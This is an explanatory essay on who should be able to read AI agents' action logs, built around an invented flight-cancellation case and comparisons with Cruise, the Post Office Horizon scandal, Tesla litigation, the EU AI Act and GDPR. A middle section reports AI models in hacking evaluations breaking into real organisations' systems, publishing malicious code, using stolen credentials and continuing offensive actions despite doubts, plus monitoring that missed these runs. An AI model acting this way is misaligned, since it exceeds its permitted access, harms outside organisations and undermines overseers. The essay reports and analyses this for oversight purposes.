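# Who should be able to read the action logs of deployed AI agents

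## What an agent's action log contains and who can read it today

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching a mailbox, running code, paying an invoice or changing a booking. Unlike a plain chatbot, which produces text and leaves the acting to a person, an agent can call outside programs and services, known as tools, on its own. It may make dozens of these calls before anyone looks at the result.

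An agent's action log records the inputs the agent received, the tool calls it made, the tools' replies, the agent's outputs, and the times and identifiers that link the entries. The most detailed logs include a transcript, which is the complete text of a run as the model saw and wrote it. The transcript includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The least detailed logs are little more than a list of calls and times.

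The companies that build and run agents now mostly decide who reads these logs, and they read the logs themselves. Someone whose ticket or job application went wrong may also want to read them to find out why, an auditor to find out how often this happens, and a journalist to check the company's account of an accident. But the logs contain a lot of material that somebody has good reason to keep private.

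### A wrongly cancelled ticket

The table below shows an invented run. Ana Kovač and her colleague Tom Brandt book their business trips through the same online travel agency, which offers customers an AI agent. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use. A separate company, the developer, trained the model and built the agent. The airline is a tool provider, because the agent calls its booking system. Ana wants to cancel her Friday flight to Lisbon, but the agent cancels Tom's flight by mistake.

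| Entry | Time | Content | Whose interests it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:10 | The developer's instructions: avoid needless questions; treat a request to cancel as consent to cancel | The developer, which regards the wording as a trade secret and may be at fault for it |
| 2 | 09:02:11 | Ana's request to cancel her Friday flight to Lisbon | Ana, whose words show what she did and did not authorise |
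| 3 | 09:02:13 | Ana's customer profile, with her passport number and date of birth | Ana, who risks identity theft; the agency, which has to protect the data |
| 4 | 09:02:16 | A search of Ana's work mailbox for "Lisbon" and "Friday" | Ana and her employer |
| 5 | 09:02:18 | The newest match: an email in which Tom gives his own booking reference and mentions that he will visit his father in hospital | Tom, who has never used the agent, and his father |
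| 6 | 09:02:22 | The model's reasoning that the reference in the newest email is probably Ana's | Ana and Tom, who need to know how the mistake began; the developer, whose rivals could learn from the text |
| 7 | 09:02:24 | A look-up of that reference, sent with an access token (a digital key) that opens every booking the agency has sold | The agency, the airline and all the agency's other customers |
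| 8 | 09:02:25 | The airline's reply: one passenger, T. Brandt, non-refundable fare | Tom; the airline |
| 9 | 09:02:29 | The model's reasoning that Ana may have booked under a colleague's name, then the call to cancel | Tom; the developer; anyone deciding who should pay |
| 10 | 09:02:31 | The airline's confirmation, and a message telling Ana that the agent has cancelled her flight | Ana, who now believes something false; Tom, who has lost his seat |

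Tom is an affected person because the agent's action affected him although he never used the agent. He would need only part of the log to understand what happened. Ana's passport number and the token's exact characters have no bearing on the mistake, and anyone who copied the token while it still worked could cancel other people's flights. But Tom's name in entry 8 is both personal data and the best evidence in the log, since it shows that the agent had data showing the mismatch four seconds before it cancelled. A rule that removed all personal data would also remove this evidence.

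The same party may also want to share log entries in some cases and withhold them in others. The developer might want to keep entry 1 from its competitors but produce it if the agency claimed that the agent had ignored its instructions. Ana might gladly show Tom entry 2 but object to showing him entry 4.

### Three partial records

No single company in the example has the whole table. The airline has a record of a look-up and a cancellation a few seconds apart, both made with a valid token. To the airline, this looks like an ordinary cancellation by an authorised travel agency. The airline has no record of Ana's request or of the email that misled the agent.

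The agency can see more, because the request, the mailbox search and the airline's replies all pass through its systems. It chooses whether to store them. It may not have entries 6 and 9 in full, since many developers hide the chain of thought or return only a summary. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, it handles the full reasoning and everything the model read. But it may have promised the agency to delete that text quickly, and it doesn't learn what happened at the airline afterwards, such as whether Tom's seat was resold. Ana has a reassuring message, and Tom may have a cancellation notice or may not learn of the cancellation until he gets to the airport.

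*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using such records for governance as well as engineering. It uses the term "activity logs" for records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and discusses them alongside identifiers that let other parties know they are dealing with an agent and monitoring that flags problems as they happen. Logs can help people trace a harm to its cause and connect it to someone's choices, while monitoring catches only what a filter can recognise in the moment. The paper also suggests that a deployer's log is more useful for understanding how a tool changes the agent's overall behaviour, and a tool provider's log for understanding the effects of the tool itself.

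Their deployer, though, was a company that ran the agent and served it to users, and in 2024 the companies serving the most capable models had also built them. The travel agency runs somebody else's model, so that view is split between two companies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, in which the user who asked for the task, the software that chose the action, the system holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be distinct. The paper reviews 89 sources and sets three conditions for a consequential action. It should be traceable to a human, it should stay within what that human delegated, and someone should be able to contest it afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three from end to end. The fictional cancellation fails the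 second condition, and Tom can hardly contest it without knowing that an agent was involved.

Some agents have no deployer. A user can download a model and run it on a personal computer, and then only the user holds the full log, if there is one. Chan and colleagues discussed asking the companies that rent out computing power to help oversee large operations of this kind, but that would not cover a single agent on a laptop.

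Logs are meant to provide auditability, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a run and after it. Developers usually build the logging, including some way for users to inspect what the agent did for them, and deployers adapt it to their own setting and protect the logs. When several agents work together, the party that coordinates them has to keep the records consistent across companies. All this is fairly uncontroversial, but the definition of auditability leaves open who the authorised parties are.

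### What companies record and keep

Ordinary users see the least, typically the final answer and perhaps a running list of steps or a condensed version of the reasoning. OpenAI has called for a ledger of actions that users could check afterwards without having to approve every step in advance. This would help Ana more than Tom, who has no account with the agent and no screen on which to read the ledger.

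Business customers that run agents on rented cloud systems can hold far more. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, recommends that every log entry include a time, a trace identifier, an agent identifier, a session identifier, the type of operation, the rationale for the decision and the outcome. AWS automatically captures reasoning, tool calls and related material for agents on its own agent service. The customer can then search the entries by field and write them to tamper-resistant storage. The guidance warns against recording only errors and exceptions. Such a log would be empty for the travel example, because every call in it succeeded.

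How long the entries last depends on why the company keeps them. AWS suggests these periods:

| Type of log | Suggested retention | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Debug | 7–14 days | Development |
| Operational | 30–90 days | Investigating incidents and recent trends |
| Compliance | 1–7 years | Audits and legal disputes |

These are one vendor's recommendations, and they are not much evidence of what its customers do. Under them, how long an entry is kept depends on how someone classified it before anything went wrong. If the agency treats model reasoning as debugging material, entries 6 and 9 could be deleted a week after the run, quite possibly before Tom's complaint reaches anyone able to look them up, while the record of the cancellation itself might be kept for seven years.

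AWS also advises companies to remove personal data before an entry is stored. It calls this the only reliable point to do so, because afterwards every reader of the log becomes a data-protection concern. This is sound advice for the passport number, but removing passenger names would erase the mismatch in entry 8 unless the agency replaced each name with a consistent placeholder, so that a reader could still see that there were two different people.

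Some customers, often businesses worried about their own secrets, want no logs kept. Chan and colleagues reported that in 2024 cloud providers were already offering them language-model services sold as keeping no logs of inputs or outputs, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. They also gave a reason for companies that do keep logs to hold them much longer. An agent's effects may surface only after it has stopped running, and a user may start a second agent with the first one's memory, in which case an investigator would need the records of both.

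Joining records across companies is harder still, because the industry has no common format for them. The obvious place for one would be the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual way of connecting agents to tools. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). MCP has a logging feature that lets a tool send log messages to the agent's side of the connection, but the protocol's July 2026 revision deprecated it. The project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) pointed developers to their programs' ordinary error output or to OpenTelemetry, a separate open standard for monitoring software. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the documentation for Python programmers, adds that nothing inside the protocol replaces the feature. It will keep working until at least 28 July 2027,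 according to Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, but under the new revision a tool sends log messages only for requests in which the agent's side asks for them.

The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the retired feature carried messages from a tool to its caller, which are useful for debugging but fall far short of an audit record. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that houses MCP, welcomed the change because the protocol works best when it defines the contract between the two sides and leaves surrounding concerns to other systems. The same revision standardized the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier. With that identifier, a single trace can follow a tool call from the application where it began, through the tool, to whatever the tool calls next. If the agency and the airline both recorded the identifier, an investigator with both logs could match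 entry 9 to the airline's cancellation immediately, instead of comparing timestamps and booking references.

But they have to record it, and somebody has to be allowed to see both logs, neither of which MCP requires. The revision also removed the session identifier sent with every call in a connection, so a tool provider that wants to group the calls from one run must now use the trace or its own identifier. Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published in September 2026, credits MCP with better control over which agents may reach which systems but faults it for having no built-in standard for tracing or logging. The criticism is slightly overstated for tracing, given the agreed field names, but it is correct for logging, because a company can follow the protocol fully and still be unable to reconstruct what its agent did.

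### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in *Article 12*, requires "high-risk" systems to technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product after sale and monitoring its operation in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database: when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the level of detail must suit the system's purpose. The article does not mention tool calls or written reasoning.

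activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers, the Act's word for developers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period that fits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is longer than any period AWS suggests for operational logs, so a company covered by the Act could not let the required entries expire on AWS's schedule.

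Both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so the agency and the developer would each be responsible for their own log, and neither would have to obtain the airline's. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them, but this does not amount to showing them the log. People's rights to a copy of their personal data and regulators' powers to demand records come from other provisions.

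None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 without rewording the three articles. They are now due to take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox gives those areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties are due to take effect on 2 August 2028.

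The amendments also narrow the range of systems the rules will cover. A system put on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For some regulated products, the Commission may limit the provider's logging duties where sector law gives equal protection. Travel booking is not among the Annex III areas, so even in 2028 the Act would probably not entitle Tom to a log from the agent that cancelled his flight.

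### Four answers

Most proposals would let one of four groups read action logs. The first is developers and deployers, who understand the systems, can repair them and already hold the data. The second is the people affected by an agent's actions, who could read the entries that concern them to learn what happened and contest it. The third is independent auditors and investigators, who could read widely under a duty of confidentiality and report what they find. The fourth is the public, who could read published logs, with sensitive parts removed, and look for errors the others had missed.

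The four are more compatible than they look, because access can differ by content, timing and purpose. Chan and colleagues distinguish summary statistics, records with identities removed, and records that name people. They separately distinguish access to everything, access through approved searches, and access to particular records for a compelling reason, and they would give each reader the least access its legitimate purpose requires. Tom might receive entries 8 to 10 within days, without the token, to recover his fare. An auditor might read ten thousand cancellations a year later, with pseudonyms in place of names, to learn how often the agent cancels the wrong person's flight. Access to entry 1 is harder to decide, because Tom would want it to help explain why the agent never stopped to ask Ana, and the developer would have the strongest reason to refuse him.

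## The case for keeping logs with developers and deployers

If Tom complained about his cancelled flight, the developer could fix the fault the same afternoon without showing him entry 1. It could instruct the agent to cancel a booking only if the passenger's name matches the customer's, then run the task again to check that the agent stops to ask. The agency could replace the token that opened every booking with one that opens only Ana's. Having a copy of the log would not let Tom do any of this himself.

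Finding out why a model did something also takes more than reading its log. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated a set of break-ins by its models in 2026, its staff re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts with some of the evidence changed, to see whether the models would act differently. They also examined the models' internal activity. Both methods require access to the model, so an outsider with only the transcript can't use them.

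### What companies have promised their customers

The logs also contain other people's confidential information. An agent at a law firm may read privileged documents, and an agent at a drug company may read safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many firms operate under rules about who may see such material and want their own trained and cleared staff to do any human review. If one more company holds the data, a firm may have to notify every customer and rewrite contracts. Firms that find it this hard to let their AI supplier keep a log are unlikely to let a journalist or a stranger with a complaint read it. Developers also have their own trade secrets to protect.

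In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of data for its most capable models, including for customers whose data it had previously not kept. It argued that a sophisticated attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, said they could not use the models on those terms. By September Anthropic had dropped the requirement in response, according to Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had announced its own system for safety monitoring without retention the month before.

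Anthropic's new arrangement, which it planned to introduce in phases from the autumn, lets a customer store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons. It sends any warning directly to the customer, without an Anthropic employee having to look at the traffic.

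This suits a bank, which has to answer to its regulator for what its agents do, but it suits the developer less well. If the bank's staff review the warnings, Anthropic's staff will probably depend on the bank to tell them about the model's faults. The scan is for misuse, so it would be unlikely to flag an agent that cancelled the wrong ticket for an honest customer.

The developer and the deployer have different interests, especially when something has gone wrong. Suppose Tom demands his fare from the travel agency. The agency would want entries 1, 6 and 9, because the developer's instructions and the model's reasoning might show that the developer should pay. The developer would rather keep those entries to itself, but it would want entry 7, which shows that the agency had given the agent far more access than one cancellation needed. The agency may have to pay for conduct it can't explain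 if only the developer can read the full log, while a developer without access may never learn that the same fault is cancelling flights at fifty other agencies. The strongest version of this position therefore gives both companies access to the logs of the runs they share, with a contract that settles in advance what each must hand over after a complaint.

### What Anthropic has learned from its own logs

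Companies can also publish what they find in logs without publishing the logs themselves. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the traffic of customers who connect their own software to Claude. It also studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using samples that included 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude classified the material, scoring each customer tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent seemed to be acting without human direction. Software grouped similar calls.

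In the Claude Code data, half of the agent's stretches of uninterrupted work lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still watching.

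Among the customers' tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. Nobody outside Anthropic could have produced these figures, and no customer's records had to leave the company. Anthropic later used a similar method on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to study how people use the tool.

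Anthropic itself reported limits to this method. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the underlying data to check Claude's classifications, and where they could check against internal data, Claude had often overestimated human involvement. They also could not reliably join separate requests from a customer's agent into one run, or tell whether a financial trade that an agent ordered had gone through, though the deployer would know both. To protect privacy, the software dropped any group of actions with too few calls or customers, so the study can describe how agents usually behave but would miss a rare and serious fault.

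Anthropic's disclosures between July and September 2026 are better evidence on whether internal readers find serious faults. They concern tests of the models' hacking ability, not customer deployments, and the models ran without some of the safeguards used in the released versions. On 23 July the company began searching the transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests that day and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

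A fifth case came from outside the company, in the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

| Model | What it did | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 | Anthropic, in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Anthropic, on 24 July |
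| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs; Mythos 5 took 17 of them | AISI, on 28 July |

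AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and then found that an agent had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm. It was in a position close to a deployer's because it was running other companies' models on its own systems. It held the logs, so it could investigate at once.

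The July search is strong evidence for the developers' case. The models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the developer's logs, they might never have found out. Anthropic also responded quickly, and within about a month it had built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs. It withheld most of the transcripts for a respectable reason, to protect the organisations that the models had broken into, though it did publish the Mythos 5 transcript.

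But Anthropic had held some of these logs for months without finding the break-ins. It started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run with third parties, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of those transcripts, automatically and after the fact. The July search missed a batch of transcripts that included the January break-in. Staff found the batch in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

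Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after the re-runs, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. When its staff edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

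The company deserves credit for publishing the less flattering account. Still, the July post came out before any transcript, so outsiders could not check the milder version. METR was also due to read the transcripts by then, so it is hard to say how much of the later candour an entirely private review would have produced. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October. But Anthropic chose to grant that access, and another company could refuse.

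### What Cruise left out

The main objection to leaving logs with companies is that they can withhold them. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, both developed and deployed its cars, so it held the full record of their driving.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after side impacts.

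By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and published. That day the company briefed several authorities, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and in full. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

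Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. But the written report it had to file within a day of the crash left out the dragging, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The ten-day report on 11 October also left it out. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to the agency on 3 November, a month after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service, got even less information. A Cruise employee telephoned one of its analysts on 3 October and said only that the car had stopped immediately and contacted the company's remote assistance. The commission asked for video two days later. The DMV told commission staff on 11 October that a longer video existed, and Cruise supplied the full version on 19 October, according to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned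 Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, the DMV said it had itself learned of the dragging only from another government agency.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. In a blog post that day, Cruise claimed to have "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The CPUC called this misleading. Cruise stopped driving nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, Newsday reported. Its chief executive and several other senior staff left. The company paid the CPUC $112,500, NHTSA $1.5 million and a federal criminal fine of $500,000. It also settled with the pedestrian for $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

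Quinn Emanuel, which conducted Cruise's own inquiry, found that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead officials in the meetings. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over its written report. The charge was giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The inquiry was frank about bad leadership, and Cruise published it in full, but anyone who read only its summary would have had a milder view of the case than prosecutors later took.

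### Whether penalties are enough

Defenders of company control can answer that the system worked. Cruise lost its permits 22 days after the crash, without the car's full logs being published, and the shutdown must have hurt it far more than the fines did. They can argue that regulators should deal with withholding by requiring companies to report incidents and punishing them for false reports. NHTSA's settlement partly supports this. Cruise had to review its earlier crash reports, and it added missing details to four of them. It also had to report every 90 days on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* has also widened California's reporting requirements for driverless cars.

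But Cruise already had a duty to report, and it left the dragging out of two written reports even though many of its employees knew about it. The omission came to light because NHTSA could compare the reports with the video and because the agencies talked to one another. The crash itself was also publicly known, since it had badly injured a woman on a city street.

An agent's mistake may leave no such sign. To the airline, Tom's cancellation looked like any other, and the companies that Claude broke into had noticed nothing. A regulator can't tell that a report is missing if it doesn't know that anything happened. A lower chance of being caught also weakens the penalty. The CPUC charged Cruise the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days. A company that expected to be caught one time in ten would face an average fine of $11,250 for the same silence. Lawmakers could raise the fines to compensate.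 The DMV's power to suspend a permit was a much bigger threat than any of the fines, but a travel agency's AI agent needs no such permit.

The reply is convincing only if someone outside the company can demand the original record and compare it with the company's account, as the CPUC did when it asked for the video. Companies could still keep the logs on their own systems, and the public need not see them, but companies could no longer decide alone whether to produce them. The companies' point about expertise would still matter, because officials who receive a raw log without an explanation may miss what is important in it. Cruise's staff knew what the video showed but left the officials to find it for themselves, so companies should have to explain the records they hand over.

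## The case for access by the people an agent's actions affect

The regulators who caught Cruise already knew about the crash. But only Tom is likely to notice that his cancellation was a mistake, because he knows he never asked anyone to cancel his flight, and neither company's records show that.

He can't do much with that knowledge alone. If he complains to the airline, it can truthfully answer that an authorised agency cancelled the booking. The agency can answer that a customer asked for a cancellation and the agent made one. To dispute this, Tom has to show that Ana meant her own ticket and that the agent took the reference from his email. The evidence for both is in the log. Without access to the log, people in Tom's position can't show how a decision was made, so a right to contest the decision is of little use to them.

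These two arguments apply to anyone an agent harms. A third argument, much older than AI, is that someone who handles another person's affairs owes that person an account of what they did. It applies to the people an agent acts for.

### What the law of agency requires

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. Lawyers, for example, are agents of their clients. Principals can't watch everything their agents do, so the law requires agents to report to them.

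*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies agency law to AI. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to have. The agent must also "keep and render accounts", which means recording the money and property it handles for the principal and reporting on them.

English courts impose similar duties. According to the Law Gazette, when the insurer Equitas suspected its broker, Horace Holman, of withholding money, a court restated the rule that an agent's records must let the principal work out the true state of the account at any stage. In 2013 the Court of Appeal let the shipping company Fairstar inspect business emails held by its former chief executive. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the court held that the right did not depend on how he had stored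 the emails or who owned them. The Federal Court of Australia has said that an agent must hand over the principal's business records and correspondence on request.

On these principles, Ana should get an account that identifies the booking, not just a message that the agent has cancelled her flight. She would then see at once that Tom's name was on the booking.

A computer program can't legally be an agent, as Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency law, so the duty would have to fall on a company. If a clerk at the travel agency had cancelled the ticket, the agency could not have refused to account for it by saying that the clerk did it, and it is hard to see why replacing the clerk with software should change that. But the duty arises only if the agency was acting for Ana. Travel agencies often act for the airline instead, and a company that sells a general-purpose AI agent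 may say that it only supplies a tool.

Kolt also points out that it is hard to establish what a model "knows", which makes a duty to disclose its knowledge hard to apply. A log partly avoids this problem because it shows what information the agent received before it acted, regardless of how the model interpreted it. A log can also provide a more detailed account of an agent's actions than most human agents could give of their own.

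But the agent's duty is to account to Ana. Tom is a third party, and agency law gives him no similar right. Kolt recognises that an agent can serve its user faithfully while harming other people, and argues that designers and regulators should consider those people's interests. He leaves open how to weigh them against the user's.

Tom complains both that the agent cancelled his flight and that it read his email. If it had read the email and then cancelled the right ticket, he would have lost nothing, but software would still have processed the news that his father was in hospital. An agent may read hundreds of emails in one run, and notifying every sender would soon become a nuisance. A sensible rule would let senders ask what an agent had read, and would require companies to notify only people whose money, bookings or legal position it had changed.

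### The Post Office's computer records

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how people can be harmed when they have to answer a computer record they can't examine. In 2000, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, and the people who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall, according to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). Horizon gave them no way to record a dispute, and even if they called a helpline, the Post Office treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt.

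Some subpostmasters borrowed money to cover shortfalls in their accounts, while others falsified the accounts to hide shortfalls they could not explain or afford to repay. The Post Office prosecuted an estimated 736 people between 2000 and 2014, according to Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024), and many went to prison.

Fujitsu held a record, known as the audit data, of every keystroke in every branch, and the Post Office had a contractual right to it. Branch operators, by contrast, could view their transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and print them on till rolls. One Post Office witness compared the length of the roll for a single busy day to the size of a large courtroom. These details come from the High Court (2019), which tried a claim by about 580 operators.

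The Post Office relied on summaries in its own management systems to decide how to handle a discrepancy, without first consulting the full audit data. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request for that data beyond a yearly allowance, and some internal documents suggested that the cost discouraged requests.

In October 2012 the summaries indicated that the operator of a branch in Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 payment for a telephone bill. The Post Office charged him for it. He paid but denied reversing anything, and he brought in a forensic accountant because he feared for his reputation. A Fujitsu engineer then checked the audit data and found that the operator was right. The High Court observed that if he had paid without disputing the charge, the Post Office would have kept money it was not owed and the internal report on the error would never have been written.

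The Post Office objected that opening the audit data for every correction to a branch's accounts would be disproportionate. It issued more than 100,000 corrections in many of those years. The judge agreed that routine corrections did not require opening the data, but he could think of "no sensible reason" to leave it unread once an operator disputed the figures. The same rule would work for AI agents. The agency should read Tom's log when he complains, but nobody has to read the log of every cancellation.

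But the keystrokes would not have cleared everyone. Many shortfalls came from bugs, which Fujitsu recorded in separate error logs. As far as the Court of Appeal knew, the Post Office disclosed none of those logs in the 42 prosecutions before it. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions that looked like the operator's own. Fujitsu kept no log of its most privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the log recorded only when they signed in and out. An operator needed these records as well as the branch's own to find out whether the system was at fault.

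The Post Office had reasons to avoid an independent review of Horizon. In 2010 a senior manager, Rod Ismay, warned that it would have to disclose any such review in court, and that any sign of doubt about Horizon would mean halting all its prosecutions. The company settled with the roughly 580 claimants in 2019, shortly before the High Court ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions under appeal, and more later that year. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. Litigation continued in January 2026, when Lee Castleton, a former operator, had a hearing in his claim against the Post Office and Fujitsu (*Claimant's Skeleton Argument*, 2026).

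Horizon was ordinary accounting software that, unlike an AI agent, did not choose what to do. Its typical fault was a false record. In Tom's case the record is accurate and the choice was wrong, so the log would help him more than keystrokes helped some of the operators. The stakes are also far lower, since Tom's case concerns a flight to Lisbon and some operators went to prison. But Tom is worse off in one respect, because the operators knew which system had produced the figures and had a few weeks of logs.

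### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died, and he was seriously injured. Neither had any connection with Tesla or its software, so their position was closer to Tom's than to Ana's.

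Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and sought the data the car had recorded around the time of the collision, because it could show what Autopilot had detected. Tesla said it did not have the data. The plaintiffs hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovered it from a copy of the memory in the car's Autopilot computer, the *Washington Post* reported in August 2025. His work also showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla then found it on its own servers. The company's lawyers described its handling of the data as clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

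On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, responsible for the rest. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Early in 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

It is unclear how much the recovered data contributed to this result, because the plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. But the case shows that a company can be wrong about whether it holds a record, and that an injured person may need an expert to prove it. The plaintiffs' expert could examine the car's computer, but a travel agent's log is on company servers, so Tom would have nothing comparable to examine if the agency told him it had no log.

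### Three legal routes to the log

Anyone in the European Union can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The organisation normally has a month to answer and can't charge for the first copy. It must also explain why it used the data, who received it and, if the data didn't come from the person, what it knows about the source. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the copy must be faithful and intelligible, and must include extracts from documents or databases where the person needs them to understand the data.

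So Tom could begin by asking the airline who had received his data. It would have to identify the agency, because it had sent his name there. He could then ask the agency for what it held about him, which should include the contents of his email, the look-up of his booking and the airline's reply. Article 15 covers him even though he never used the agent.

But the copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others, which can include trade secrets. In another 2023 case, a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who had also worked there, wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the look-ups. He could have the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights and the employees' own rights did not outweigh his. Similarly, the agency would probably tell Tom when and why its agent opened his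 booking, but it could remove Ana's passport number and most of her mailbox search.

The model's reasoning is a harder case. The sentence in entry 9 about a colleague's name concerns both Tom and Ana, so Tom has a fair claim to it. Entry 1, the developer's instructions, contains no personal data. Tom might learn its substance through another part of Article 15, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. That would depend on whether losing a seat is a serious enough effect under the GDPR. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a company can't refuse such an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. It has to give the disputed material to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests.

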